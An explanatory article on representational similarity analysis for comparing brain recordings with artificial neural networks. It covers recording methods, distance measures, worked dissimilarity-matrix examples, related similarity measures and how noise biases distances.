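# Representational similarity analysis and the use of neural recordings to make artificial networks more human-like

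## Background: comparing activity in brains and in artificial networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for comparing two systems that process information, such as a brain region and a layer of an artificial neural network. It tests whether inputs that evoke similar activity in one system also evoke similar activity in the other. The neuroscientists Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models to one another. *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) reports that the 2008 article had been cited more than 3,300 times. Since 2016, researchers have also used brain recordings to train artificial networks, hoping to make the networks more human-like.

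### Activity patterns

Suppose a monkey looks at a photograph of a dog while electrodes record from 100 of its neurons. The neurons fire brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and researchers count each neuron's spikes in the fraction of a second after the picture appears. They show the picture several more times and average the counts for each neuron. The resulting list of 100 numbers is the activity pattern for the photograph. A photograph of a car gives another list of the same length.

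The same kind of list is easier to get from an artificial network. The network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. When the network is given the dog photograph, a layer of 4,096 units produces a list of 4,096 activations. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) defines an activity pattern more generally as one value per measurement channel for a single input, whatever the channel is. A spike count discards the order in which the spikes came, so a researcher who thinks timing matters can put timing in the list instead.

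A list of numbers is also a point in a space. With two neurons, the first count gives the position along one axis and the second count gives the position along the other. With 100 neurons there are 100 axes, and distance is calculated the same way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region as a space in which every object a person might see is a point. The distances between the points make up the representational geometry.

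Geometry describes how far apart the patterns evoked by different inputs are, not just whether they differ. Kriegeskorte and Kievit review a study in which Brouwer and Heeger measured responses to colours at two stages of the human visual system. The patterns for different colours could be told apart at the earlier stage, but the distances between them matched the similarities that people perceive only at the later stage. Such distances matter for generalisation. If a region's patterns for dogs lie close together and far from its patterns for cars, the next region can respond to all the dogs in the same way with little further processing.

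Researchers in this field usually use "representation" to mean the pattern of activity that an input evokes. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen apply the word to a brain only if later neurons also use the information in the pattern, in a way that contributes to behaviour. Recording alone cannot establish this, so an experimenter has to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes too.

### What the recordings measure

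The numbers in a brain's activity pattern depend on the instrument used to record it. Most of the data for comparisons with networks come from five kinds of recording, all of which are incomplete and noisy.

Electrode arrays implanted in the brain can time individual spikes from nearby cells, but they reach only a small fraction of the brain's neurons. *64-Channel Carbon Fiber Electrode Arrays for Chronic Electrophysiology* put the state of the art, around 2020, at roughly 3,000 neurons recorded with eight Neuropixels probes (thin probes with 384 recording sites each), in an animal brain that may hold a hundred million. Implanting the electrodes also damages the tissue they are meant to record.

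Two-photon imaging uses a laser microscope to scan neurons containing a molecule that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. According to *Wide-Field Calcium Imaging of Neuronal Network Dynamics In Vivo*, wide-field versions of the technique can follow thousands of neurons at once and still resolve single cells. The glow rises and fades more slowly than a spike, so spike timing is blurred in the recording.

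Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires no surgery, so it is the usual choice for studying people. It divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and measures blood oxygenation in each. Blood responds to neural activity with a delay of seconds, so fMRI shows where activity occurred much better than when. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record voltage changes to the millisecond, but the tissue between the brain and the electrodes spreads the signal. *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* reports that EEG's spatial resolution is on the scale of centimetres.

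Electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) avoid much of that spread. *Functional imaging of the exposed brain* puts their resolution below a centimetre. Placing them requires an operation, and the people who have them are mostly patients, many awaiting surgery for epilepsy. A single surface electrode in a human still sums synaptic activity from about 100,000 neurons, according to an estimate cited in *Multiple states in ongoing neural activity in the rat visual cortex*.

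Two pictures may evoke quite different patterns across the neurons in a voxel but the same total, in which case fMRI makes the brain's responses to them look more similar than they are. All five methods are also noisy. The same picture never produces exactly the same measurements twice, so experimenters show it repeatedly and average the results. A trained network in ordinary use, however, returns the same activations for a picture every time.

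### The visual pathway from V1 to IT

Most comparisons between brains and networks concern vision, particularly the ventral stream, a chain of areas in the cortex that supports object recognition. It begins at the primary visual cortex (V1), passes through V2 and V4, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to simple line segments at particular orientations. At the front of IT, some neurons respond to whole objects or faces, as *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* describes.

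Later responses are also more tolerant of changes in how an object appears. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes the representation in IT as selective for an object's identity and tolerant of changes in its position, size, pose and background. Kriegeskorte and Kievit reproduce recordings from macaque monkeys in which patches of cortex midway along the face-processing route respond similarly to faces seen from the same angle, even when the faces belong to different people. Further forward, the same person evokes similar patterns from different angles.

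People and macaques can recognise an object from a glimpse of less than a tenth of a second. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, argue that the brain does this through a largely feedforward cascade, in which signals mostly run from early areas to late ones without waiting for feedback. Consistent with this, *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI* estimates that responses in people peak after about 50 to 110 milliseconds in V1 and about 80 to 200 milliseconds in a late area of the ventral stream.

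An image-recognition network is organized somewhat like the brain's visual system, with early layers feeding later ones and an object label at the end. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe a test based on this resemblance, in which researchers give the brain and the network the same images and compare each layer with the corresponding brain area to see whether the network's representations change from stage to stage as the brain's do.

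### The correspondence problem

In the example above, the monkey's recording has 100 numbers and the network layer has 4,096. There is no given match between units and neurons, so subtracting one list from the other makes no sense. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini call this a correspondency problem. It also arises between two people in the same scanner, because their voxels do not match cell for cell. Comparing electrode recordings from a monkey with fMRI from a person raises the same problem, as does comparing EEG with fMRI in one person.

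One solution is to estimate how the network's units correspond to the recorded neurons. A researcher can fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to each neuron's responses, then measure how well these sums predict responses to new images. This measure is called linear predictivity. Fitting the weights requires data, generally a separate set, and can raise the network's score somewhat because the weights can stretch or ignore parts of its representation.

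The other solution does without the links and is older than modern networks. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that an internal representation need not resemble the object it stands for. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among representations match the relations among the objects.

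Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, built a theory of vision on the idea, proposing that the visual system describes a shape by its similarity to a small number of reference shapes. Part of his evidence was that people misjudge local curvature, surface orientation and even size, yet judge consistently which shapes are alike. In one of the experiments behind that claim, Cutzu and Edelman (1996), in *Faithful representation of similarities among three-dimensional shapes in human vision*, generated shapes from known parameters so that they could compare the true arrangement of the shapes with the arrangement implied by people's responses, and found that the two agreed.

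Edelman also distinguished degrees of faithfulness. The weakest requirement is that different objects get different representations, which gives no basis for generalising from one object to another. A stronger one is that each object keeps its nearest neighbour, which preserves natural groupings. If the representation preserves the whole rank order of distances between pairs of objects, the original arrangement can be recovered apart from its position, orientation and overall scale.

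Philosophers had meanwhile encountered the correspondence problem in debates about meaning. Paul Churchland had suggested that the meaning of a state in a neural network lies in its position relative to other states. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could then say whether states in two networks had the same meaning, because the networks' spaces have different axes and perhaps different numbers of them. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) responded by computing the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of *m* inputs in each network, then correlating the two lists of distances. Each list has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 entries, however many units the network has.

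They tried it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five categories. Networks with 3 to 10 units in the middle layer had nearly the same geometry, with an average correlation of 0.934 between the distances separating their activation patterns. The correlation with the distances among the raw inputs was only 0.232, so the networks had not just reproduced the geometry of the inputs.

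A second claim, that networks with different "sensory organs" also converge, has weaker support. Laakso and Cottrell encoded the colours in four ways. Networks using three of the encodings agreed closely (above 0.8), but those three were already strongly correlated as inputs. The fourth encoding, based on each sample's number in a sequence, had almost nothing in common with the others, so it was a better test. Agreement between networks using it and the other networks was somewhat lower in the first experiment and fell to about 0.3 in the second, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

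Ten years later, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini applied the approach to brain data. They put the distances for all pairs of inputs into a table, called the representational dissimilarity matrix, and compared tables from brains, models and behaviour.

### Three senses of "human-like"

Calling a network human-like can mean that its geometry matches a brain's, that it makes the errors people make, or that, like people, it still recognises things when the input is distorted. The distortion might be blur, an unusual pose or an adversarial perturbation (a small change to an input, chosen to make a network err).

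A network can be more accurate than people and less like them, so its errors need a separate measure. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares each model's answer to a silhouette with the most common answer among ten human observers, and separately with the correct answer. A network that labels the outline of a bear as a dog loses a point for accuracy, but gains one for agreement if most of the observers also said "dog". The two scores diverge in the paper's results. A further score measures whether the model and the observers fail on the same items. Its ceiling is the observers' agreement with one another, since people do not all make the same mistakes.

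Networks and humans can also differ in how much image distortion they tolerate. *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* (2014) found that models handled large changes in properties such as size, position and pose less well than humans did. A network could do well on these changes and still fail under noise or an adversarial perturbation.

There is poor evidence that a network with a more brain-like geometry also makes more human-like errors. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) analysed 80 vision models with complete results on 69 measures of agreement with brains or behaviour. The average correlation between measures was 0.198, and some pairs of neural and behavioural scores correlated negatively. This could be because being human-like is several different properties or because some of the measures are bad, and the average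 does not show which. Either way, researchers cannot assume that a gain on one measure comes with a gain on another without testing both.

Much of the neural data comes from animals, mostly monkeys and mice, because recording from many single neurons requires opening the skull. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, measured human performance on 64 object-recognition tests and recorded from monkey V4 and IT using the same images. They found that weighted sums of the IT firing rates accurately predicted human performance, which supports using monkey IT as a stand-in for human object recognition, at least on those tasks. Generalising from mice to humans is harder, because mice have much less sharp eyesight and their visual cortex is organised differently. If a network comes to resemble a mouse's visual cortex, whether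 it has also become more human-like in any of the three senses has to be tested separately.

### The two disputed questions

Researchers disagree about what a match between brain and network shows. Some argue that the geometry of a representation determines what later stages can read out of it, so a close match over a rich set of inputs is good evidence that brain and network represent those inputs in the same way. Critics such as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues reply that systems with different mechanisms can produce similar geometries, so a high similarity score alone is weak evidence of how either system works.

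The other dispute is about whether training on recordings gives networks anything they could not get more easily by other means. Supporters hold that brains have solved problems of perception in ways that labelled images and text do not convey, and that a network can learn some of these solutions from recorded activity. Sceptics suspect that the gains come from side effects of the extra training, such as smoother responses, and that scrambled recordings or ordinary training techniques would work as well.

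## How representational similarity analysis works

In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini demonstrated their method on human vision. They took fMRI responses to visual objects from early visual cortex and from the fusiform face area, a patch of the ventral stream that responds strongly to faces, and compared both regions with computational models that ranged from simple to complex. The procedure has five steps: choose the inputs, record the activity patterns, compute a distance for each pair of patterns, enter the distances in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and correlate two RDMs. The steps are simple, but several involve a choice that can change the result, including which of two models ranks higher.

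### Choosing inputs and recording patterns

The brain and the network must receive the same inputs, because each row and column of an RDM stands for one input. Four objects give 6 pairwise distances, and 118 images give 6,903.

*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used 118 images. The researchers recorded people's responses to them with fMRI and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and gave the same images to a deep network. They then computed one RDM for each brain region in the fMRI data, one for each millisecond of the MEG data and one for each layer of the network. Voxels, magnetic sensors and network units don't correspond in any obvious way, but every RDM had 118 rows and 118 columns, so the researchers could compare any two.

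Scanner time is limited, so showing more images means repeating each one less often. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) favours many images over many repeats. The estimate for any one image will be very noisy, but comparing two RDMs combines evidence from all the images. He also advises against averaging the responses to all faces or all houses before the analysis, because groupings that the experimenter did not anticipate can still show up if every image keeps its own row.

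Activity patterns are harder to obtain from fMRI than from spike counts or network activations, because blood flow responds so slowly that the responses to successive images overlap. Researchers usually model each voxel's signal as the sum of the delayed responses expected from each image, and find the response strengths that best fit the signal.

An RDM can also be built from behavior or a conceptual model, without activity patterns. People can rate how similar two objects look, or an experimenter can record how often people confuse them or how long they take to tell them apart. Kriegeskorte also allows for conceptual models, which nobody has turned into a working program. For example, a researcher can fill in an RDM by hand from the hypothesis alone that a region separates animals from tools.

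### Measuring the distance between two patterns

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. For patterns *x* and *y* with one value per neuron,

d(*x*, *y*) = √[ Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² ]

where the sum runs over the neurons. Correlation distance is 1 − *r*, where *r* is Pearson's correlation between the two patterns:

*r* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*y*ᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − ȳ)² ]

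Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of patterns *x* and *y* across neurons. The correlation distance is 0 when the patterns are perfectly correlated, 1 when they are uncorrelated, and 2 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

The two distances can rank pairs of patterns in opposite orders. Suppose four neurons fire 1, 2, 3 and 4 spikes to one picture and 2, 4, 6 and 8 to another. The second pattern is double the first, so the correlation distance is 0, while the Euclidean distance is about 5.5. If the patterns are instead 5, 6, 5, 6 and 6, 5, 6, 5, each neuron's count differs by only one spike. The Euclidean distance falls to 2, but the correlation distance rises to 2, the largest value it can take.

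They do have a simple relation once the patterns are normalised, meaning that the researcher subtracts each pattern's average and rescales the pattern to length 1. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Advanced topics talk*, derives it from a right-angled triangle. Draw the normalised patterns as two arrows from the same point. The cosine of the angle between them is *r*. Going from the tip of one arrow to the tip of the other means moving 1 − *r* along the first arrow and √(1 − *r*²) at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras

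d² = (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*²) = 2(1 − *r*)

Correlation distance is therefore half the squared Euclidean distance between normalised patterns. Everything that separates the two measures comes from the normalisation.

Whether to normalise depends on what the researcher wants to know. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that correlation distance does not depend on a region's overall level of activity, so the analysis complements older studies that measured only that level. But that level may carry information. If a region responds to a bright picture and a dim one with the same profile at different strengths, the correlation distance between the two responses is zero, so the analysis treats the pictures as identical.

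Rescaling also causes a problem when responses are weak. If two pictures barely activate a region, the patterns they produce are mostly noise. These patterns will be roughly uncorrelated, so the correlation distance between them will be near 1, as though the region responded to the pictures very differently. Noise also tends to make Euclidean distances too large, and removing that bias requires repeated measurements.

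### An example with four objects

Suppose a researcher shows a cat, a dog, a hammer and a spoon to a person and to a network, and obtains the correlation distances below. The numbers are invented. The last column shows a model that distinguishes only animals from tools, so the distance is 0 for objects of the same kind and 1 for objects of different kinds.

| Pair | Brain | Rank | Network | Rank | "Animal or tool" |
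|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| hammer–spoon | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| dog–hammer | 0.8 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| cat–hammer | 0.9 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| cat–spoon | 1.0 | 5 | 0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| dog–spoon | 1.1 | 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |

Arranged as an RDM, the brain's distances look like this:

| | cat | dog | hammer | spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
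| **dog** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| **hammer** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **spoon** | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every distance between two objects appears twice, because the distance from cat to dog is also the distance from dog to cat. The diagonal is all zeros because it holds each object's distance from itself. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe such a matrix as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The representation in this example emphasises the difference between animals and tools.

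The researcher compares the brain with the network by correlating the six distances on one side of the diagonal. The diagonal must be left out because its zeros are the same in every RDM and would inflate the correlation. If the off-diagonal distances in these two RDMs kept their averages and spreads but were uncorrelated, including the diagonals would still give a Pearson correlation of about 0.53.

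Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances. The network has the same order as the brain except for two swaps. In the brain the hammer is closer to the dog than to the cat, and the spoon is closer to the cat than to the dog. In the network both are the other way round. Four of the six ranks are therefore off by one, and with *n* = 6 distances and rank differences δ,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4)/210 = 0.89

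The "animal or tool" model has ties, so its two small distances share the rank 1.5 and its four large ones share 4.5. The shortcut formula no longer applies, but Pearson's correlation between the two lists of ranks gives 0.83. This is a high score for a model that cannot process a picture and has no information that distinguishes cats from dogs. It is also the highest score that a model with these ties can reach against six distinct distances. Most of the network's 0.89 could therefore reflect only the separation of animals from tools. To show that the network captures anything finer, we have to compare distances within each of the two groups of tied pairs. The evidence there is mixed. The network's cat–dog distance is smaller than its hammer–spoon distance, as in the brain, but both of the network's mistakes are among the four large distances.

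### Choosing how to compare two RDMs

Spearman's correlation is one of several options. *Comparing RDMs*, part of the documentation for the rsatoolbox software package, orders them by how much they assume. The strictest test would require the model to predict the distances exactly, which is almost never realistic because signal strength varies between people and recording sessions. Cosine similarity allows the two sets of distances to differ by a constant factor, but a predicted distance of 0 must still correspond to a measured distance of 0. Pearson's correlation drops that requirement and needs only a straight-line relation between the two sets, while rank correlations such as Spearman's need only the distances to be in the same order.

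| Comparison with the brain | Network | "Animal or tool" |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Spearman's, with ties broken at random | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Kendall's τ_a | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The crude model scores higher than the network on Pearson's correlation. The brain's distances fall into two clumps, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 1.1, and the crude model reproduces the gap between them perfectly. The network separates the clumps less clearly, since its hammer–spoon distance (0.4) is not far below its cat–hammer distance (0.6). Rank correlation, unlike Pearson's, does not depend on the size of the gap.

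Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend rank correlation when there is no reason to expect a linear relation, for example when comparing an RDM from fMRI with one from another source. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons, and nobody knows exactly how this pooling stretches or compresses the distances. If pooling preserves their order, it does not change the rank correlation. Unlike Pearson correlation, rank correlation also gives the same result for Euclidean and squared Euclidean distances. However, it ignores the relative sizes of the distances, so it cannot test a model's prediction that one distance should be three times another.

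Spearman's correlation favors models that leave some distances tied, which is why the crude model did so well. One remedy is to break its ties at random and average the correlation over all the ways of breaking them. The crude model's score then falls from 0.83 to 0.69.

Kendall's τ_a has a similar effect. It is the number of pairs of distances that the model puts in the same order as the brain, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 15 in this example. The crude model gets 8 right and makes no prediction about the other 7, so it scores 8/15. The network gets 13 right and 2 wrong, so it scores 11/15.

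To test whether the agreement is better than chance, researchers usually shuffle the object labels of one RDM repeatedly, moving rows and columns together, and recompute the correlation each time. Shuffling the individual distances would be wrong because they are not independent. For instance, a bad measurement of the cat affects all three distances that involve the cat.

Four objects have only 24 possible orders, which is far too few for this test. Eight of them leave the "animal or tool" model unchanged, so a third of the shuffles do as well as the true labels. For the network, two of the 24 orders reach a correlation of at least 0.89, giving a *p* value of 0.08. One is the original order, and the other swaps the cat and the dog, which gives a perfect correlation of 1. With 118 images, there are too many possible orders to test them all, so researchers use a random sample.

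### What an RDM leaves out

An RDM does not record which neurons responded to which stimuli. Suppose one population has two neurons, one that fires only to animals and one that fires only to tools, while another has two neurons that both fire to everything.

| | Population A: neuron 1 | neuron 2 | Population B: neuron 1 | neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| dog | 5 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
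| hammer | 0 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| spoon | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The two populations have identical Euclidean RDMs, although a scientist recording from single cells would describe them very differently. The cat and the dog are 5 apart in both, since √(5² + 0²) = √(4² + 3²) = 5. The cat and the hammer are 14.1 apart in both, and the other four distances also match.

The populations match because B is a rotated copy of A. Its responses come from the rule

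neuron 1 in B = 0.8 × (neuron 1 in A) − 0.6 × (neuron 2 in A) + 7
neuron 2 in B = 0.6 × (neuron 1 in A) + 0.8 × (neuron 2 in A)

The coefficients 0.8 and 0.6 rotate the four points about the origin by about 37 degrees, and the added 7 shifts them along one axis. Neither operation changes the distances between the points. With more neurons there are many more possible rotations, so the same RDM can arise from a very wide range of single-neuron tuning, from neurons that each respond to one kind of stimulus to neurons that each respond to a mixture of many kinds.

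Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen compare brain data to an onion whose layers a researcher can remove one at a time. The outermost layer is where in the cortex each neuron sits, and the next is how the neurons are tuned. Removing both leaves the representational geometry. A linear decoder discards still more information. It takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activity to tell, say, animals from tools, so it uses only one direction through the space of neural activity. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* contrasts such a decoder with the full table of distances, which captures the information available along every direction, provided that the researcher first rescales the data so that the noise is equal in all directions.

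Representational similarity analysis discards the tuning of individual neurons partly on purpose. Kriegeskorte's 2009 review compares the fine detail of a population's activity to fingerprints, which are unique to each person even though fingers do the same job in everyone. This detail gets in the way when researchers want to know whether two brains distinguish the same objects, but it may be the most interesting part for those studying how the neurons do it.

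Rotation can change correlation distances, because correlation depends on each pattern's average across neurons, which a rotation generally changes. In population B, for example, the response to the spoon is 4 and 4. This pattern does not vary across neurons, so its correlation with any other pattern is undefined. The spoon's pattern in population A does not have this problem. The claim that "RSA is invariant to rotation" is therefore true for Euclidean distance but not, in general, for the correlation distance that many studies use.

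### Related measures

Several other measures compare a brain with a network, and they differ mainly in which changes to the activity do not affect the score. Their definitions use a table *X* of the network's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and a table *Y* of the brain's responses, with the same rows and one column per neuron. Each column's average is subtracted from its entries, so every unit and neuron averages 0 across the inputs.

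**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares tables of similarities instead of distances. The similarity between inputs *i* and *j* in the network is the sum, over units, of the products of their centred activations. These similarities form the table *K* = *XX*ᵀ, and the brain's form *L* = *YY*ᵀ. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ² )

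It runs from 0 to 1. Its value doesn't change if the activity space is rotated or shifted, or if all the activity is multiplied by one constant, as with comparisons of Euclidean RDMs.

The two methods resemble each other because their tables hold the same information. The squared Euclidean distance between inputs *i* and *j* is *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ, and *K* can be recovered from the squared distances. The scores can still differ because CKA includes the diagonal of *K*, which holds each input's squared distance from the average pattern, and weights the entries differently. In the four-object example, if the patterns are normalised, linear CKA is 0.97 for both the network and the "animal or tool" model, so it barely separates them.

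**Procrustes distance** is what remains after rotating one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible. Scale *X* and *Y* so that the squares of all the entries in each table sum to 1, and add columns of zeros to the narrower table if their widths differ. Then

d_P = min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ = √( 2 − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖\* )

where *Q* ranges over all rotations and reflections, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its principal directions). A distance of 0 means that the two sets of points coincide after rotation, and the maximum is √2. Procrustes distance is unaffected by the same changes as linear CKA. Unlike CKA it is a true distance, so if network A is close to network B and B is close to C, A cannot be very far from C.

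**Canonical correlation** permits much more than rotation. It looks for a weighted sum of network units and a weighted sum of neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = max over *a*, *b* of corr(*Xa*, *Yb*)

It then finds the next-best pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it runs out of dimensions. Researchers often report the average correlation across the pairs. The correlations stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of either table, including stretching and shearing as well as rotation. A direction in which the network's activity hardly varies can therefore count as much as the direction in which it varies most.

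This freedom makes the plain version useless when there are more units than inputs. If a layer of 4,096 units is shown 118 images, some weighted sum of the units will typically reproduce any set of 118 responses exactly. Every canonical correlation is then 1, regardless of how the brain responded. Researchers avoid this by first reducing each table to its few most important dimensions or by penalising large weights, but the result depends on how they do so.

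**Linear predictivity** rests on the fitted weighted sums described earlier. For neuron *j*, the researcher chooses the weights *w*ⱼ and constant *c*ⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢⱼ − *x*ᵢ*w*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)² + λ‖*w*ⱼ‖²

where *x*ᵢ is the network's activity for input *i* and *y*ᵢⱼ is the neuron's response. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to inputs held back from the fitting, usually averaged over neurons. The second term penalises large weights, with λ setting how heavily, and it is there for the reason just given: with thousands of units and a few hundred images, unpenalised weights would fit the noise.

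When λ is 0 and there is enough data to determine the weights, linear predictivity, like canonical correlation, is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the network's activity. When there is a penalty, only rotations and shifts are guaranteed to leave it unchanged, because shrinking a useful unit's activity means it needs a larger weight, which increases the penalty. Rotating the brain's activity can change the average score even without a penalty, because each neuron is predicted and scored separately, and a rotation replaces the neurons with mixtures of well-predicted and badly predicted ones.

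Linear predictivity is also the only one of these measures that depends on which system is used to predict the other. A network might have 1,000 units, of which 50 reproduce a brain region exactly and 950 respond strongly to things the region does not represent. The network would predict the region perfectly, because the fitted weights on the 950 can be zero, but the region would predict most of the network badly. The 950 would also dominate an RDM computed from all 1,000 units, so its correlation with the brain region's RDM could be low.

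*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* acknowledges that the linear mapping it uses picks out whatever in the model predicts brain responses, and can obscure the parts of the model that are quite unlike the brain. Those parts lower the network's RSA score, which is fair if the whole layer is supposed to model the region, but harsh if the region's representation is only one of the things the layer contains. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, regard the two approaches as complementary, since predicting each response shows how single neurons are tuned, while RSA shows the distances between population responses.

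The measures give clearly different results when one axis is stretched. In a copy of population A from the rotation example, the tool neuron fires ten times as much, with 100 spikes for the hammer and 50 for the spoon. The last column below compares this copy with the original.

| Measure | Changes to the network's activity that leave the score alone | Score after the tenfold stretch |
|---|---|---|
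| Pearson's correlation of Euclidean RDMs | rotation, reflection, shift, overall scaling | 0.81 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, shift, overall scaling | 0.92 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | rotation, reflection, shift, overall scaling | 0.37 |
| Canonical correlation | any invertible linear transformation, shift | 1 |
| Linear predictivity, without a penalty | any invertible linear transformation, shift | 1 |

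Canonical correlation and linear predictivity treat the copy and the original as the same representation, since a later stage could undo the stretch by reducing one weight. The other three treat them as different, because the distance between a hammer and a spoon is ten times that between a cat and a dog in the copy, while the two distances are equal in the original. Spearman's correlation between the two RDMs is 0.97, so a researcher who used ranks would hardly notice the change.

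## Measuring geometry from noisy recordings

The distances in the examples so far were exact, but distances computed from brain recordings contain errors. Noise on average makes two patterns look further apart than they are, so the errors do not average out over many pairs of images. If the noise is stronger for some images than for others, an RDM can show structure that comes from the experiment rather than the brain.

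### Why noise inflates distances

If a brain region responds identically to two pictures, the true distance between its response patterns is 0. Noise still makes the recorded patterns differ, so the measured distance is above 0.

To see how far above, let δᵢ be the true difference between the two patterns in channel *i* (a neuron, voxel or electrode), and suppose that each measurement has independent noise of variance *s*². The measured difference is δᵢ + *g*ᵢ, where the noise *g*ᵢ has variance 2*s*² because the variances of two independent errors add. The measured squared Euclidean distance is then

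Σᵢ (δᵢ + *g*ᵢ)² = Σᵢ δᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ δᵢ*g*ᵢ + Σᵢ *g*ᵢ²

The first term on the right is the true value. The second averages to zero, since *g*ᵢ is positive as often as negative. The third is a sum of squares, so its average is positive, with each channel adding 2*s*² on average and all *P* channels adding 2*Ps*². With 100 channels and a noise variance of 1, a true squared distance of 0 is measured as 200 on average, and one of 50 as 250.

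Showing each picture ten times and averaging the responses would cut the excess from 200 to 20, which is still large compared with a true distance of 50.

If the excess is the same for every pair, it does limited harm. Adding 200 to all the squared distances preserves their order and their Pearson correlation with a model's distances, but it changes their ratios (50 and 100 become 250 and 300), which distorts cosine similarity.

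Uneven noise is worse because it can change the order of the distances. Suppose there are 100 channels, the noise variance is 1 per channel for a single presentation, and most pictures have 20 usable presentations. The excess for a pair of such pictures is 100 × (1/20 + 1/20) = 10. If the researcher has to discard all but 5 presentations of one picture, the excess for every pair involving that picture is 100 × (1/5 + 1/20) = 25. A pair with a true distance of 40 can then be measured as 65, while a pair with a true distance of 50 is measured as 60. Using a rank correlation doesn't correct this reversal.

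Noise that two pictures share has the opposite effect, because it cancels when the researcher subtracts one pattern from the other. This happens in fMRI when pictures appear close together in time. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, simulated four conditions in a fixed order, with noise but no brain signal. The noise in neighbouring conditions had a correlation of only 0.15. They compared the data with two models, one that grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither model was right, but the first fitted the data better in about three quarters of the simulations, because it grouped neighbouring conditions.

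### Cross-validated distances

Cross-validation removes the excess. The researcher splits the recordings into two halves with independent noise and computes the difference between the two patterns separately in each half. Instead of squaring one difference, she multiplies the first half's difference by the second half's, channel by channel, and adds up the products:

Σᵢ (δᵢ + *g*ᵢ)(δᵢ + *h*ᵢ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² + Σᵢ δᵢ*h*ᵢ + Σᵢ δᵢ*g*ᵢ + Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

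Here *g*ᵢ is the noise in the first half and *h*ᵢ the noise in the second. All three noise terms now average zero. The last one does because *g*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are independent, so they have opposite signs as often as the same sign. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016) give this derivation in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*. They note that the halves of an fMRI experiment should come from different scanner runs, since responses within a run overlap and their errors are related.

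With more than two runs, the researcher multiplies the difference from each run by the difference from every other run and averages the products. An ordinary distance computed from the averaged patterns also includes each run's difference multiplied by itself, which causes the bias.

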